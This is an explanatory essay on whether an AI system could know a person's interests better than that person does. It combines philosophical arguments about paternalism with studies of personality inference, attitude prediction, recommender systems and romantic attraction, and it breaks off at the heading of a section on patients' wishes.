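# Whether an AI could know a person's interests better than that person

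## What does it mean to know a person's interests better than they do?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system knows a person's interests better than that person does if its judgments about what is good for them are more accurate than their own. Whether any system could do this is partly a factual question about how well software and people each make such judgments. It is also a philosophical question, because it isn't obvious that there is always a fact about what is good for someone, or that anyone else could overrule them about it. Philosophers have long argued about whether the state, a doctor or a parent could know a person's interests better than that person does. Developers now face the same question about AI as a design problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI meant to support human flourishing, asks what should happen when a system's assessment of someone's long-term flourishing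 conflicts with the preferences they express, which is a hard question only if the system might be right.

A person's interests are whatever promotes their wellbeing, meaning how well their life goes, whether or not they want or choose it. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as shown by what the person says or does. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg uses "interest" similarly in *Harm and Self-Interest*, where a person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning that they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. He distinguished having a stake in something from wanting it. A football fan with no money on the match may want a win intensely but loses nothing by a defeat, except in the thin sense of being disappointed. Health is in a person's interest even if they have stopped wanting it. People can therefore be wrong about their own interests, which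 would be impossible if their interests were simply their current preferences.

### Five things a model might know

Suppose Ruth has run the payroll office of a building firm for eleven years and is wondering whether to leave. A small charity has offered her a post at two-thirds of the pay. She gives a language model (a program trained on text that can read and reply in ordinary language) all her emails and messages from those eleven years, and asks it what to do. The model might have learned any of these from the archive:

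1. Her traits: how anxious, orderly or sociable she is compared with other people.
2. Her next choice: whether she will in fact hand in her notice.
3. Her future feelings: how she would feel, month by month, if she stayed and if she left.
4. What she would want on reflection, with full information and a clear head. This is her idealised preference.
5. What is good for her: which option would make her life go better.

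"It knows me better than I know myself" could refer to any of them, and success at one does not imply success at another.

The model may be right that Ruth is cautious, but cautious people do leave jobs, for instance when staying starts to look riskier. What she does will also depend on things other than her traits, such as her mortgage, her mother's health and what the charity's director said on the phone last night.

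Now suppose the model also correctly predicts that Ruth will stay in her job, based on the three resignation letters she has written in eleven years and never sent. Forecasts of behaviour are scored on whether they come true, so a high score doesn't show whether staying is a sound decision or a mistake she keeps making, or how she will feel afterwards.

An accurate forecast of Ruth's feelings would not settle what she would want on reflection either. She could accept that the charity would leave her more tired and more worried and still want to go, because she cares about the work for reasons other than how it would feel.

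People seem to notice at least one of these gaps when they take advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which participants read advice on dilemmas and chose among AI advisers. They favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from their own. An adviser can evidently match someone's values without matching their choice, and people may care more about the values. The study recorded only which adviser people chose, so it doesn't show whether anyone reconsidered their decision or whether the favoured adviser was right.

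Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether what Ruth would want on reflection can differ from what is good for her. On some theories, the two are the same. On others, she could think perfectly clearly and still want something that is bad for her.

But an outsider can sometimes know the last item on the list while knowing almost nothing about the other four. In *Medicine and Well-Being*, the philosopher Daniel Groll discusses Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes and a gangrenous toe. His physician, Dr Garcia, concludes that he could die without an amputation. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent to decide. Groll argues that even if Mr Johnson refuses, there is no real doubt about what would be best for him. Dr Garcia can know this without understanding Mr Johnson's personality or foreseeing his refusal. This judgment doesn't even require medical knowledge, since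 everybody knows that it is normally better to live without a toe than to die.

That works because staying alive is what Feinberg called a welfare interest, an indispensable means to nearly anything else a person might want. He contrasted these with ulterior interests, which rest on long-range goals such as raising a family or writing a book. A person has a stake in those goals because they desire them, so if the desire changed, the interest would too. The desire has to be deep-rooted and stable, not a passing wish. Ruth's decision is mostly about ulterior interests, so common knowledge won't settle it. Someone has to find out which of her wants run deep, and eleven years of messages are at least the right kind of evidence for that.

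### Better than whom, and at what?

The claim that an AI could know a person's interests better than that person does has a definite meaning only once we specify the domain, the criterion for "better", the information each side has, and which version of the person the AI is being compared with.

An outsider may know more than a person about one part of a decision and less about another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, uses the example of a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination (the end), and the device is supposed to find a better route (the means) than the driver would. Similarly, a model could easily estimate better than Ruth what the charity's pension is worth, or how often charities of that size run out of money, without having any advantage on what she wants a working life for. Groll draws a similar line for doctors, who have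 expertise in the medical means to some parts of wellbeing but no special expertise about ends. Sunstein allows that means and ends are sometimes hard to separate, though he thinks most cases are easy. Ruth's case is one of the harder ones because, although her salary is a means, the colleagues she has lunch with every day are hard to classify as either.

The criterion is the measure of the truth used to score both the model's judgment and the person's, and the choice of criterion can change which judgment counts as correct. In *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023), the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe separates standards that come from the person's own values, as their "true" or "ideal" self would hold them, from standards that come wholly from outside, such as the attitudes of their society. One of his cases is Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days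 after the accident, he tells his wife that he wants his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, he had imagined just such an accident and told her that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. His request looks like a mistake if the criterion is the values he had long lived by, but not if it is what he values now.

Ben-Moshe adds that evidence about someone's true self mostly lies in their past judgments. Evidence about their ideal self, the person they would be with more imagination or more coherent values, mostly lies in judgments they have yet to make. A model that has read Ruth's messages therefore has plenty of evidence about her true self but little about her ideal self. It can show that she has always put security first, but it will have much more trouble telling whether her interest in the charity is a lapse or the beginning of a change of mind.

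Letting Ruth judge the advice afterwards may not settle whether it was in her interests. Sunstein examines a test of this kind, on which an intervention succeeds if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves", and finds cases where it gives no single answer. In one such case, Mary's employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she prefers it. Had the default been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have preferred that instead. If Ruth is like Mary, she will be glad she stayed if she stays and glad she left if she leaves, so two models that give her opposite advice would both pass the test. Sunstein concludes that such cases require some direct inquiry into welfare.

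Another worry is that an adviser may help produce a person's later judgment that its advice was right. In another of Sunstein's examples, a man who liked using his phone while driving sees vivid warnings, stops, and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. That change looks harmless, but Sunstein also recalls the last lines of *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

Groll thinks that patients are often far better placed than clinicians to know which ends are good for them, because the clinician has often never met the patient and picked up the chart a few minutes ago. That reason doesn't apply to a model that has read a decade of someone's correspondence, though Ruth still knows a great deal that she never wrote down. Any advantage in information the model has may also be short-lived, because it can tell her what it found. Once she has heard about the pattern of the three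 unsent letters, she knows about it too, and the model may no longer know her interests better than she does. It would be much harder to show that a model knows something about her good that she could not appreciate even after an explanation.

The AI could be compared with Ruth tonight, unaided, with Ruth after a month of thinking with the facts in front of her, or with Ruth in five years, looking back. These versions of Ruth can disagree about her interests. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. The older smokers give more weight to health and less to style. A model might predict this regret, but to say that it therefore knows the young smoker's interests better, one has to hold that the older self is the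 better judge and has not merely acquired different tastes.

The criterion also limits which versions of Ruth a model could outdo. If the criterion is what Ruth would want on reflection, or what she would judge in hindsight, a model can at best match the Ruth who has reflected or is looking back. By such criteria, it can know better only than a less well-placed version of her, usually her present, unaided self, and only in the fairly modest sense that it might reach her eventual conclusion before she does. It could know better than Ruth at her best only if what is good for her did not depend on what she would conclude.

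### Why people are thought to know best

The traditional view is that people nearly always know their own interests better than anyone else does. Its classic statement is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives two separate grounds. The first is that people have more information about themselves. Mill wrote that about their own feelings and circumstances, "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge ..." of anyone else. The second is that people care more about how their own lives go. Mill wrote that the individual "is the person most interested in his own well-being", and that other people's interest in it, strong personal attachments aside, is trifling by comparison.

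The first ground is about evidence, and a person can have the best evidence and still draw a poor conclusion from it. Ruth knows what her Sunday evenings are like, but she may be wrong about whether her job is the cause. Mill was also comparing the individual with society, which has to act on general presumptions and often misapplies them to individual cases because it sees those cases only from outside. A model that has read Ruth's messages depends less on such presumptions, so Mill's argument is somewhat weaker against it. This is truer of her circumstances than of her feelings, because the messages contain only the feelings she chose to put into words.

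Caring supports knowledge less directly. People who care more tend to look harder and to be less satisfied with a convenient answer. A model can read eleven years of email without getting bored, so it hardly needs to care in order to look hard. It matters more whose purposes its judgment serves. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) hopes that AI "Choice Engines" could help people overcome missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose, but he warns that self-interested actors might use such systems to exploit the same weaknesses. Caring can also mislead, because it gives Ruth a strong motive to believe that her eleven years were well spent.

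Mill did not think the presumption held everywhere. In his economic writing he made an exception for people who decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future, because he thought individual judgment deserves trust when it rests on actual, and especially present, experience. Ruth could presumably find another payroll job, so her decision is not irrevocable. But she has experienced only one of her two options, so by Mill's reasoning she should be a better judge of the life she has than of the one she is being offered.

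Feinberg's version, in his book *Harm to Self*, is more guarded than Mill's most sweeping passages. He accepted that people usually do best for themselves by making their own decisions, with rare exceptions. Still, he refused to base the right to choose on that generalisation. In a passage that Arneson quotes, he says that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and that for this reason alone the person must decide what to do with it, for better or worse.

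Knowing a person's interests better than they do therefore does not by itself entitle anyone to decide for them. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He notes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even if Dr Garcia is right about the toe, the decision is presumptively Mr Johnson's. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, attacked the idea of the state as guardian of citizens whose interests it often knows better than they do. He objected that adults whom the state treats as children will lose the power to judge for themselves, an objection that does not dispute the state's better knowledge. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* cites Mill's related view that people develop their faculties only by making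 choices. That would be a reason to leave the decision to Ruth even if the model were always right.

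## Can a model judge someone's personality and attitudes better than friends, or than the person?

Ruth's personality is the easiest to test of the five things a model might know about her, because psychologists have standard questionnaires for it. Most researchers measure the Big Five: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The best-known comparison of software with human judges is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. It compared a statistical model with people's Facebook friends.

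Youyou and colleagues studied 86,220 volunteers who filled in a 100-item questionnaire about themselves and shared their Facebook Likes, the clicks users make to show they approve of films, musicians, causes and products. The researchers fitted a regression, here a formula that gives each Like a weight and adds up the weights to estimate a person's score on a trait. Liking Salvador Dalí or meditation, for example, was associated with high openness. Friends and relatives of some of the volunteers judged them on a ten-item questionnaire. The model's judgments had a correlation (r) of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, and the friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

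Whether the model did better than a human judge depended on how many Likes it had and how well the judge knew the person. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to do better than all of these judges except the spouse.

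The gap between 0.49 and 0.56 is real but small. A commentator writing for the test publisher Hogan Assessments calculated that, if asked only whether someone is above or below average on a trait, friends would be right 74.5% of the time and the model 78%. That conversion is rough, and for scores that follow a bell curve the figures are closer to 66% and 69%, but the difference is a few points in both cases. The commentator also noted that Likes and friends' ratings predicted the self-ratings largely independently, so the friends evidently knew things that the Likes didn't reveal.

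### Self-report as the criterion

A more serious problem is that accuracy was judged against the volunteers' own descriptions of themselves. A friend who saw that someone was lazier than they admitted would have been scored as less accurate. The researchers had fitted the regression to self-descriptions, so it was built to reproduce how people describe themselves, including their mistakes.

This criterion also prevents a model from outperforming the person, because the person's own questionnaire answers count as correct. The 0.56 is therefore some evidence that the model knew the volunteers better than their friends did, but not that it knew them better than they knew themselves. To show that, researchers need a criterion outside the questionnaire, such as school grades or job performance, which may not match the person's view of themselves.

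*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) lists three criteria that psychologists use together to assess the accuracy of personality judgments: whether different observers agree with each other, whether they agree with the person's own judgment, and whether their judgments predict what the person does. Only the third can show that an observer is right and the person wrong.

Youyou and colleagues did run a test of the third kind, using the trait scores to predict life outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's scores predicted such outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. So a model can pick up something about a person that the person's self-description misses, though it is less clear that this was personality. Someone who has liked a brand of vodka or a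 political party has more or less disclosed their drinking or their politics, and scores calculated from Likes could carry that information without measuring any trait correctly.

### What other people see better

Studies with human judges provide better evidence that people can be wrong about their own traits. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that whether people judge a trait better in themselves than others do depends on how easy the trait is to observe and how much people care about having it. Anxiety goes on mostly inside a person, so the anxious person should be the better judge of it. Nearly everyone would like to be intelligent, which should make it hard for people to judge their own intelligence fairly.

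Vazire gave 165 volunteers tasks that objectively measured several traits. According to Science 2.0, the volunteers were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Volunteers, friends and even strangers judged extraversion equally well.

Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that the people closest to the volunteers often rated them more highly than the volunteers rated themselves. Those generous ratings were still in roughly the right order, with the smartest volunteers near the top. The self-ratings had almost no relation to the truth, because people did not simply overrate themselves on the traits they cared about; some rated themselves too high and others too low. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she attributes these errors to motives,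 which are strong because people have so much at stake in judging themselves, and which do not always lead people to flatter themselves.

Later work supports the general idea but not every detail. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave performance tests of six abilities to 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds, and collected ratings from the teenagers and their peers. In the younger group, only the peers could judge verbal intelligence. Both the teenagers and their peers could judge creativity, a better result for self-knowledge than Vazire's. A later paper from the same group, *Believing in one's abilities*, reports that people mostly knew more than others did about their own ability to understand themselves and deal with other people.

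The largest body of evidence is Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis of 263 samples and 44,178 people. Other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Observers were slightly more accurate if they had spent more time around someone, but much more accurate only if they were close to the person, especially when judging inner traits like emotional stability. That fits with how well spouses did against the model that used Likes. On this evidence, Ruth's colleagues may know better than she does how good she is at running a payroll office, but are less likely to know how much the job worries her.

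An outsider can know someone's traits better than that person does, at least for traits that show in behaviour or that people badly want to have. The same explanation could apply to a model, which has no pride at stake in whether Ruth is clever. But the model's training matters. If people's ratings of their own intelligence are almost useless as a measure of it, a model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would get a perfect score by the usual criterion, agreement with self-ratings, but would judge intelligence just as badly as people judge their own.

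### Language models as judges

Youyou and colleagues needed thousands of completed questionnaires to fit their formula. A language model can read something a person wrote and fill in the questionnaire for them without that preparation. How well this works varies widely between studies.

Attempts to infer personality from social media posts have given fairly weak results. In the 2024 paper *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now old. The models' ratings correlated with self-ratings at about 0.3, as did Facebook friends' ratings in the 68 cases where the researchers had them. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* covers two years of posts per person and reports correlations with self-ratings from 0.18 for neuroticism to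 0.31 for openness, even after correcting for errors in the self-ratings.

Interviews did not help language models judge personality much in one large benchmark. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) describes giving three language models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), concludes that most methods agreed only to a limited extent with the interviewees' self-ratings. The 555-interview benchmark may understate what is possible, since it included a small model (GPT-4.1 Mini) and measured each trait with only two questions, which gives a noisy measure to compare against.

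The strongest recent results come from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They collected daily video diaries from some people and asked others to say whatever came into their heads. Seven commercial language models then rated the speakers' personalities from their words. The ratings agreed with self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better, and averaging the seven models worked best. A similar study of mental health symptoms, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the models' ratings and the patients' or volunteers' own reports. Earlier research found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 for informants such as family, friends and clinicians.

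These studies' results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of text. People write Facebook posts for an audience, and neuroticism, which Vazire classed as hard to observe, was the trait the models judged least accurately from them. A person thinking aloud reveals some of what friends normally can't see. Ruth's emails would fall in between. She wrote nearly all of them to somebody, but a few of those people were close to her, and she never sent the resignation letters.

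Wright and colleagues compared the models with friends only indirectly, taking the figures for human judges from earlier research rather than asking their own participants' friends for ratings. The models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. But according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, nobody yet knows whether they would predict major life outcomes, such as health or career success, better than people's self-ratings do. Without that result, one can't say that a language model knows someone's personality better than they do.

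### Predicting someone's answers

Traits are a coarse summary of a person, and two people with the same trait scores can disagree about religion, money and how to bring up children. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test on attitudes. The researchers revised it in 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5, a current language model from Anthropic. They built what others call digital twins, in which a language model receives data about one person and answers questions as that person would.

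An automated voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), completed a Big Five questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money, with decisions such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Claude predicted the first set of answers from various kinds of information about each person. The researchers left out the survey questions Claude was predicting and, for personality, every answer about the trait in question.

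| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error, Big Five (1–5 scale) | Average error, games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's typical answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Claude, with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude, with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Claude, with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
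| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race, party and ideology were hardly better than guessing the most popular answer every time. With the interview and survey answers together, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency. Conventional software trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did equally well, at 72.6%. A smaller language model did better, at 75.2%, after Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers and gave it the interviews and surveys.

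The bottom row of the table shows test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later. It is a more sensible benchmark than 100%, because one in five answers changed within two weeks. Few people can have changed their minds that much in that time. More often, presumably, they had no firm view or read the question differently the second time. People's second answers still matched their first answers more often than Claude's predictions did.

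Unstable answers also make a model look worse than it is, because nobody can predict the random part of an answer. Psychologists have a standard correction for this. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability is how well each set of scores correlates with a repeat of itself. On survey questions with ordered answers (from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", say), the correlation between Claude's predictions and the participants' answers was 0.64. The participants' answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later. Claude's were almost identical when the researchers ran it twice, at about 0.98. So the corrected figure is:

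0.64 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.74

This is an estimate of how well Claude's predictions would match people's settled attitudes if nobody ever answered carelessly or on a whim. Squaring it gives about 0.55, so the predictions account for a little over half of the variation in those attitudes between people. By the same formula, the participants would score exactly 1, because 0.76 divided by the square root of (0.76 × 0.76) is 1.

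By the same arithmetic, a judge who knew everybody's settled attitude exactly would correlate with their answers on a given day at the square root of 0.76, or about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.76 people achieve themselves. A future model could therefore exceed test-retest agreement by being more consistent than the person, but it would only know more reliably what the person tends to say. The correction removes random error but not consistent error. If Ruth wrongly calls herself easygoing on every questionnaire, her answers still count as perfectly reliable, even if her whole office knows she isn't.

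For personality, Park and colleagues' headline correlation of 0.86 isn't directly comparable with the 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues got from Likes, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.86 measures how well a model predicts the shape of one person's profile, for instance whether Ruth is more conscientious than outgoing. Many people's profiles presumably have similar shapes, since Claude scored 0.73 on this measure from demographics alone. Youyou and colleagues measured how well a model can tell who is higher and who is lower on each trait. On that measure Claude, with the two-hour interview, also reached 0.56, or 0.61 after correction. The two studies used different people and questionnaires, and Claude had no training on other participants' scores. Still, a far more capable model with a two-hour interview was not clearly much more accurate than a regression on Facebook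 Likes.

Much of what Claude got right came more or less directly from the participants. Park and colleagues estimated that participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Someone who mentioned being a full-time student, for example, probably had no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy barely fell, from 69.4% to 68.7%, so Claude relied much more on what people said about their lives than on how they said it. Claude's knowledge of the participants was therefore largely second-hand, and it would be surprising if it went far beyond what they knew about themselves.

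The economic games come closest to an outside check, because they record what people did with real money. The interview and survey answers didn't help here. Claude's error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with those answers, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. With the interview, its predictions of who would be more generous or trusting in a given game had a correlation of only 0.11 with the actual choices, though the participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of only 0.44. Claude tended to predict choices that earned more money than the ones people made (one of several distortions in digital twins). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values and how they see themselves without showing how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do, such as everyday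 computer use.

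## Can a model predict what someone will like?

The behavioural records that Park and colleagues propose adding already exist for people's tastes. Streaming services and online shops keep years of ratings, purchases and clicks, which recommender systems use to predict what each user will like or choose and to rank items accordingly. Taste also allows a fairer comparison between software and the person than a personality questionnaire, where the person's own answers count as correct. Ruth can say beforehand how much she expects to enjoy a film, software can make its own prediction, and her reaction when she watches it may prove either prediction wrong.

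### How similar users predict a rating

The standard method is collaborative filtering, which predicts how someone will rate an item from other people's ratings. The World Economic Forum's *How do websites know what to recommend to you?* (2014) explains that the software first scores other users' similarity to that person by how far their ratings overlap, then weights each user's opinion by that score. In this made-up example, three users have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ruth hasn't seen the courtroom drama.

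| | Heist film | Musical | War film | Courtroom drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Amir | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Beth | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

1. Compare Ruth with the other two on the films they have all rated. Her ratings differ from Amir's by 1 point on every film. They differ from Beth's by 3, 4 and 2 points, which is 3 on average.
2. Turn each average difference into a similarity score. One simple formula is 1 ÷ (1 + average difference), which gives Amir 1/2 and Beth 1/4.
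3. Average their ratings of the courtroom drama, weighting each by similarity: (1/2 × 5 + 1/4 × 2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 4.

The prediction for Ruth is 4, whereas a plain average of Amir's and Beth's ratings would be 3.5. The software does the same for every film she hasn't seen and recommends those with the highest predictions. Real systems have far more users, and they usually correct for people who rate everything generously. Many use correlations as similarity scores. Beth's low rating would then count in the film's favour, because she and Ruth tend to disagree.

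The calculation uses only ratings, not what the films are about or why Ruth likes them. It depends on there being someone like Amir, whose ratings resemble hers, and on Ruth having rated enough films for the software to find him. Pennock and Lawrence (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Unified Collaborative and Content-Based Recommendation in Sparse-Data Environments*, note that pure collaborative filtering tends to fail for users with uncommon interests and those it has little information about.

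### Software against friends and family

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes someone would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends or family did. They chose humour because it ought to favour human judges, since friends and couples spend years finding out what makes each other laugh.

Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column for the Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a museum in Chicago, mostly friends or relatives who had come together. Each person rated the same 12 jokes without seeing their partner's screen. They then saw their partner's ratings of four randomly chosen jokes and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. The software also started from four ratings, but it used a model of how ratings of any four jokes relate to ratings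 of the rest, built from the ratings of 454 people.

People were fairly good at predicting what someone would like, but the software was better. Sunstein calls the gap large but gives no figure. The researchers ran several other contests with thousands of people, and the software won them all.

The software may have won because ratings from 454 people showed it which jokes usually get a laugh, rather than because it knew more about the partner. A husband hearing the jokes for the first time has little to go on except whether he laughed himself, so he could understand his wife's sense of humour very well and still lose. The task also left out choosing what to share, which friends may be good at. *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing* (2014) treats picking an item for a friend, based on what one knows about them, as a more natural kind of recommendation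 than working from a profile of their ratings.

People were reluctant to rely on the software even though it did better. Yeomans and colleagues found that this was partly because people think human recommendations are easier to understand. Most of us can imagine how a sister would guess what we'd laugh at, but not how a formula built from the ratings of hundreds of strangers would. The researchers conclude that a recommender system has to be understandable as well as accurate.

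In another study of jokes, software passed a test that Claude failed on survey answers. Rosenbusch's *How well can psychological science predict laughter?* reports that predicted ratings were closer to people's reactions than the same people's later reactions were. A joke may be less funny the second time, which would have made the later reactions easier to beat and the result less impressive. The study also didn't have people forecast their own reactions before hearing the jokes.

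Rosenbusch also found that people's past reactions to jokes were by far the best predictor of which jokes they would like. Psychological measures that researchers have linked to humour added only a little. A list of jokes Ruth has laughed at would therefore be much more useful than her personality scores for predicting what will make her laugh.

### Reasons as well as ratings

A rating records how much someone liked a thing but not why. If Ruth gives the heist film five stars, she may have loved the plot or the lead actor, or just been in a good mood. A click is even weaker evidence, because behavioural data do not directly measure the mental state behind the behaviour (Kleinberg et al., 2023).

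What people write can supply some of the missing reasons. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) starts from the idea that people have preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves. On this view, Ruth's five stars come from a more general preference, such as a liking for stories in which a careful plan goes wrong. If she has written that down, a language model can apply it to a new film that nobody has rated, whereas collaborative filtering would first need a rating from another viewer, such as Amir.

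Cruz and colleagues compared three records of what users like: the usual grid of users and items used in collaborative filtering, a free-form written profile of each user's preferences, and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the profile. When the software had little history for a user, predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as the history grew. The table kept most of the useful information in the text, so the advantage seems to have come mainly from the profiles' content rather than subtleties of wording.

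This suggests that a model with Ruth's emails but no ratings could still predict what she will like, at least among the things she writes about. Its knowledge would be mostly second-hand, though, like Claude's knowledge of the people in the interview study. Combining all three records gave the best predictions, so the record of what users did evidently contained something the descriptions left out. Some of that may be tastes people have never noticed in themselves, but it could equally be details nobody bothered to write down.

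### Attraction between two people

Software has done much worse at predicting whether one person will be attracted to another. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) describes a study of two samples of students at speed-dating events, one of 163 and one of 187. The students first filled in a half-hour questionnaire on more than a hundred traits and preferences, including their personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each student had about twelve four-minute dates and rated after each one how much they desired the other person.

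Joel and colleagues separated these ratings into three parts: how much a student desired their dates in general, how much their dates generally desired them, and how much one person desired a particular other person beyond both tendencies. The third part was the largest, and it is what matchmaking companies say they can predict. The researchers then used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can detect complicated combinations of traits. They also fitted the software to the first sample and tested it on the second.

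| What the software had to predict | Variation explained within a sample | Correlation with actual desire in the second sample |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone desires their dates in general | 5–18% | 0.19 |
| How much their dates desire them in general | 18–27% | 0.26 |
| A man's desire for a particular woman | None | −0.06 |
| A woman's desire for a particular man | About 1% at best | 0.02 |

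Most versions of the software did worse at predicting attraction between particular pairs than predicting the average for everyone. The method could explain 16–29% of the variation in this kind of attraction when it was given what the students reported straight after each date, such as whether they had felt any chemistry. That is hardly a forecast, though, because feeling chemistry with someone is very close to being attracted to them.

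The software may have failed partly because it had no record of whom each student had been attracted to before, the kind of evidence that worked best for jokes. Joel and colleagues offer other explanations. The questionnaire may have missed the traits that matter, or attraction may depend on many tiny interactions between traits, which only a study of many thousands of people could detect. Attraction may also depend on what happens when two people meet. Unlike a joke, which is the same for every reader, a person behaves differently with different dates.

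The result has limits. The students were all about the same age, and Joel and colleagues expect that age or religion would predict some attraction in a more mixed group. Four minutes is also too short to test whether a couple would be happy together for years.

Later work has not clearly shown that a model can predict attraction between people who have yet to meet. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners. The participants already knew of these people, so even a very accurate model of how their interest rose and fell would not predict attraction between strangers.

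People's own accounts of what they want do not seem to help here either. In earlier research that Joel and colleagues cite, a woman who said she preferred extraverted men was no more likely to be attracted to a man who called himself extraverted. The students had some insight into how choosy they would be. But nobody asked them to predict how much they would like each date, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better than the software.

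### Software against the person's own forecast

Most of the research doesn't compare software's predictions with the person's own. The joke experiments compared software only with other people. To compare it with the person, researchers have to collect both predictions in advance and check them against the rating the person gives afterwards. Jokes are hard to use for this because once people have heard a joke, they can no longer predict their reaction to it. Films are better, since people usually know something about a film before they watch it.

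Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, spent six months following more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films. From time to time they asked users how good they expected certain unseen films to be and how sure they were. For each user, the researchers had randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most highly for that user into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group, and the researchers asked about films only from the first and second.

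Users watched about 1.2% of the films the researchers left alone, 1.4% of those they only asked about, and 3% of those recommended. Users were more likely to watch a film if they were confident it would be good. When they were unsure, a recommendation moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. So people make their own forecasts, and they treat the software's prediction as information when they have little else to go on.

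The experiment measured how recommendations influence people, not whose forecasts were more accurate. But that influence makes the forecasts hard to compare. Once Ruth has seen that the site expects her to give a film four stars, that prediction affects her own. A fair test has to record her forecast before she sees the site's.

The most relevant result on taste comes from *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. Software could well judge Ruth's taste better than her friends do, but worse than Ruth does.

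Ruth likely has an advantage because she knows about films she saw at the cinema or at her sister's house and never rated, and she knows whether she is sick of courtroom dramas. But some of her advantage may have little to do with self-knowledge. She makes both the forecast and the rating, so if she never gives anything five stars, she will allow for that without trying. She may also rate a film highly partly because she expected to like it. A model with eleven years of her messages would have much more to work with than a list of ratings, so it might reduce her advantage.

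A recommender system can be useful to Ruth even if it predicts her tastes less accurately than she does, because it can rank thousands of films she has never heard of.

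## Can a model say what a patient would want?

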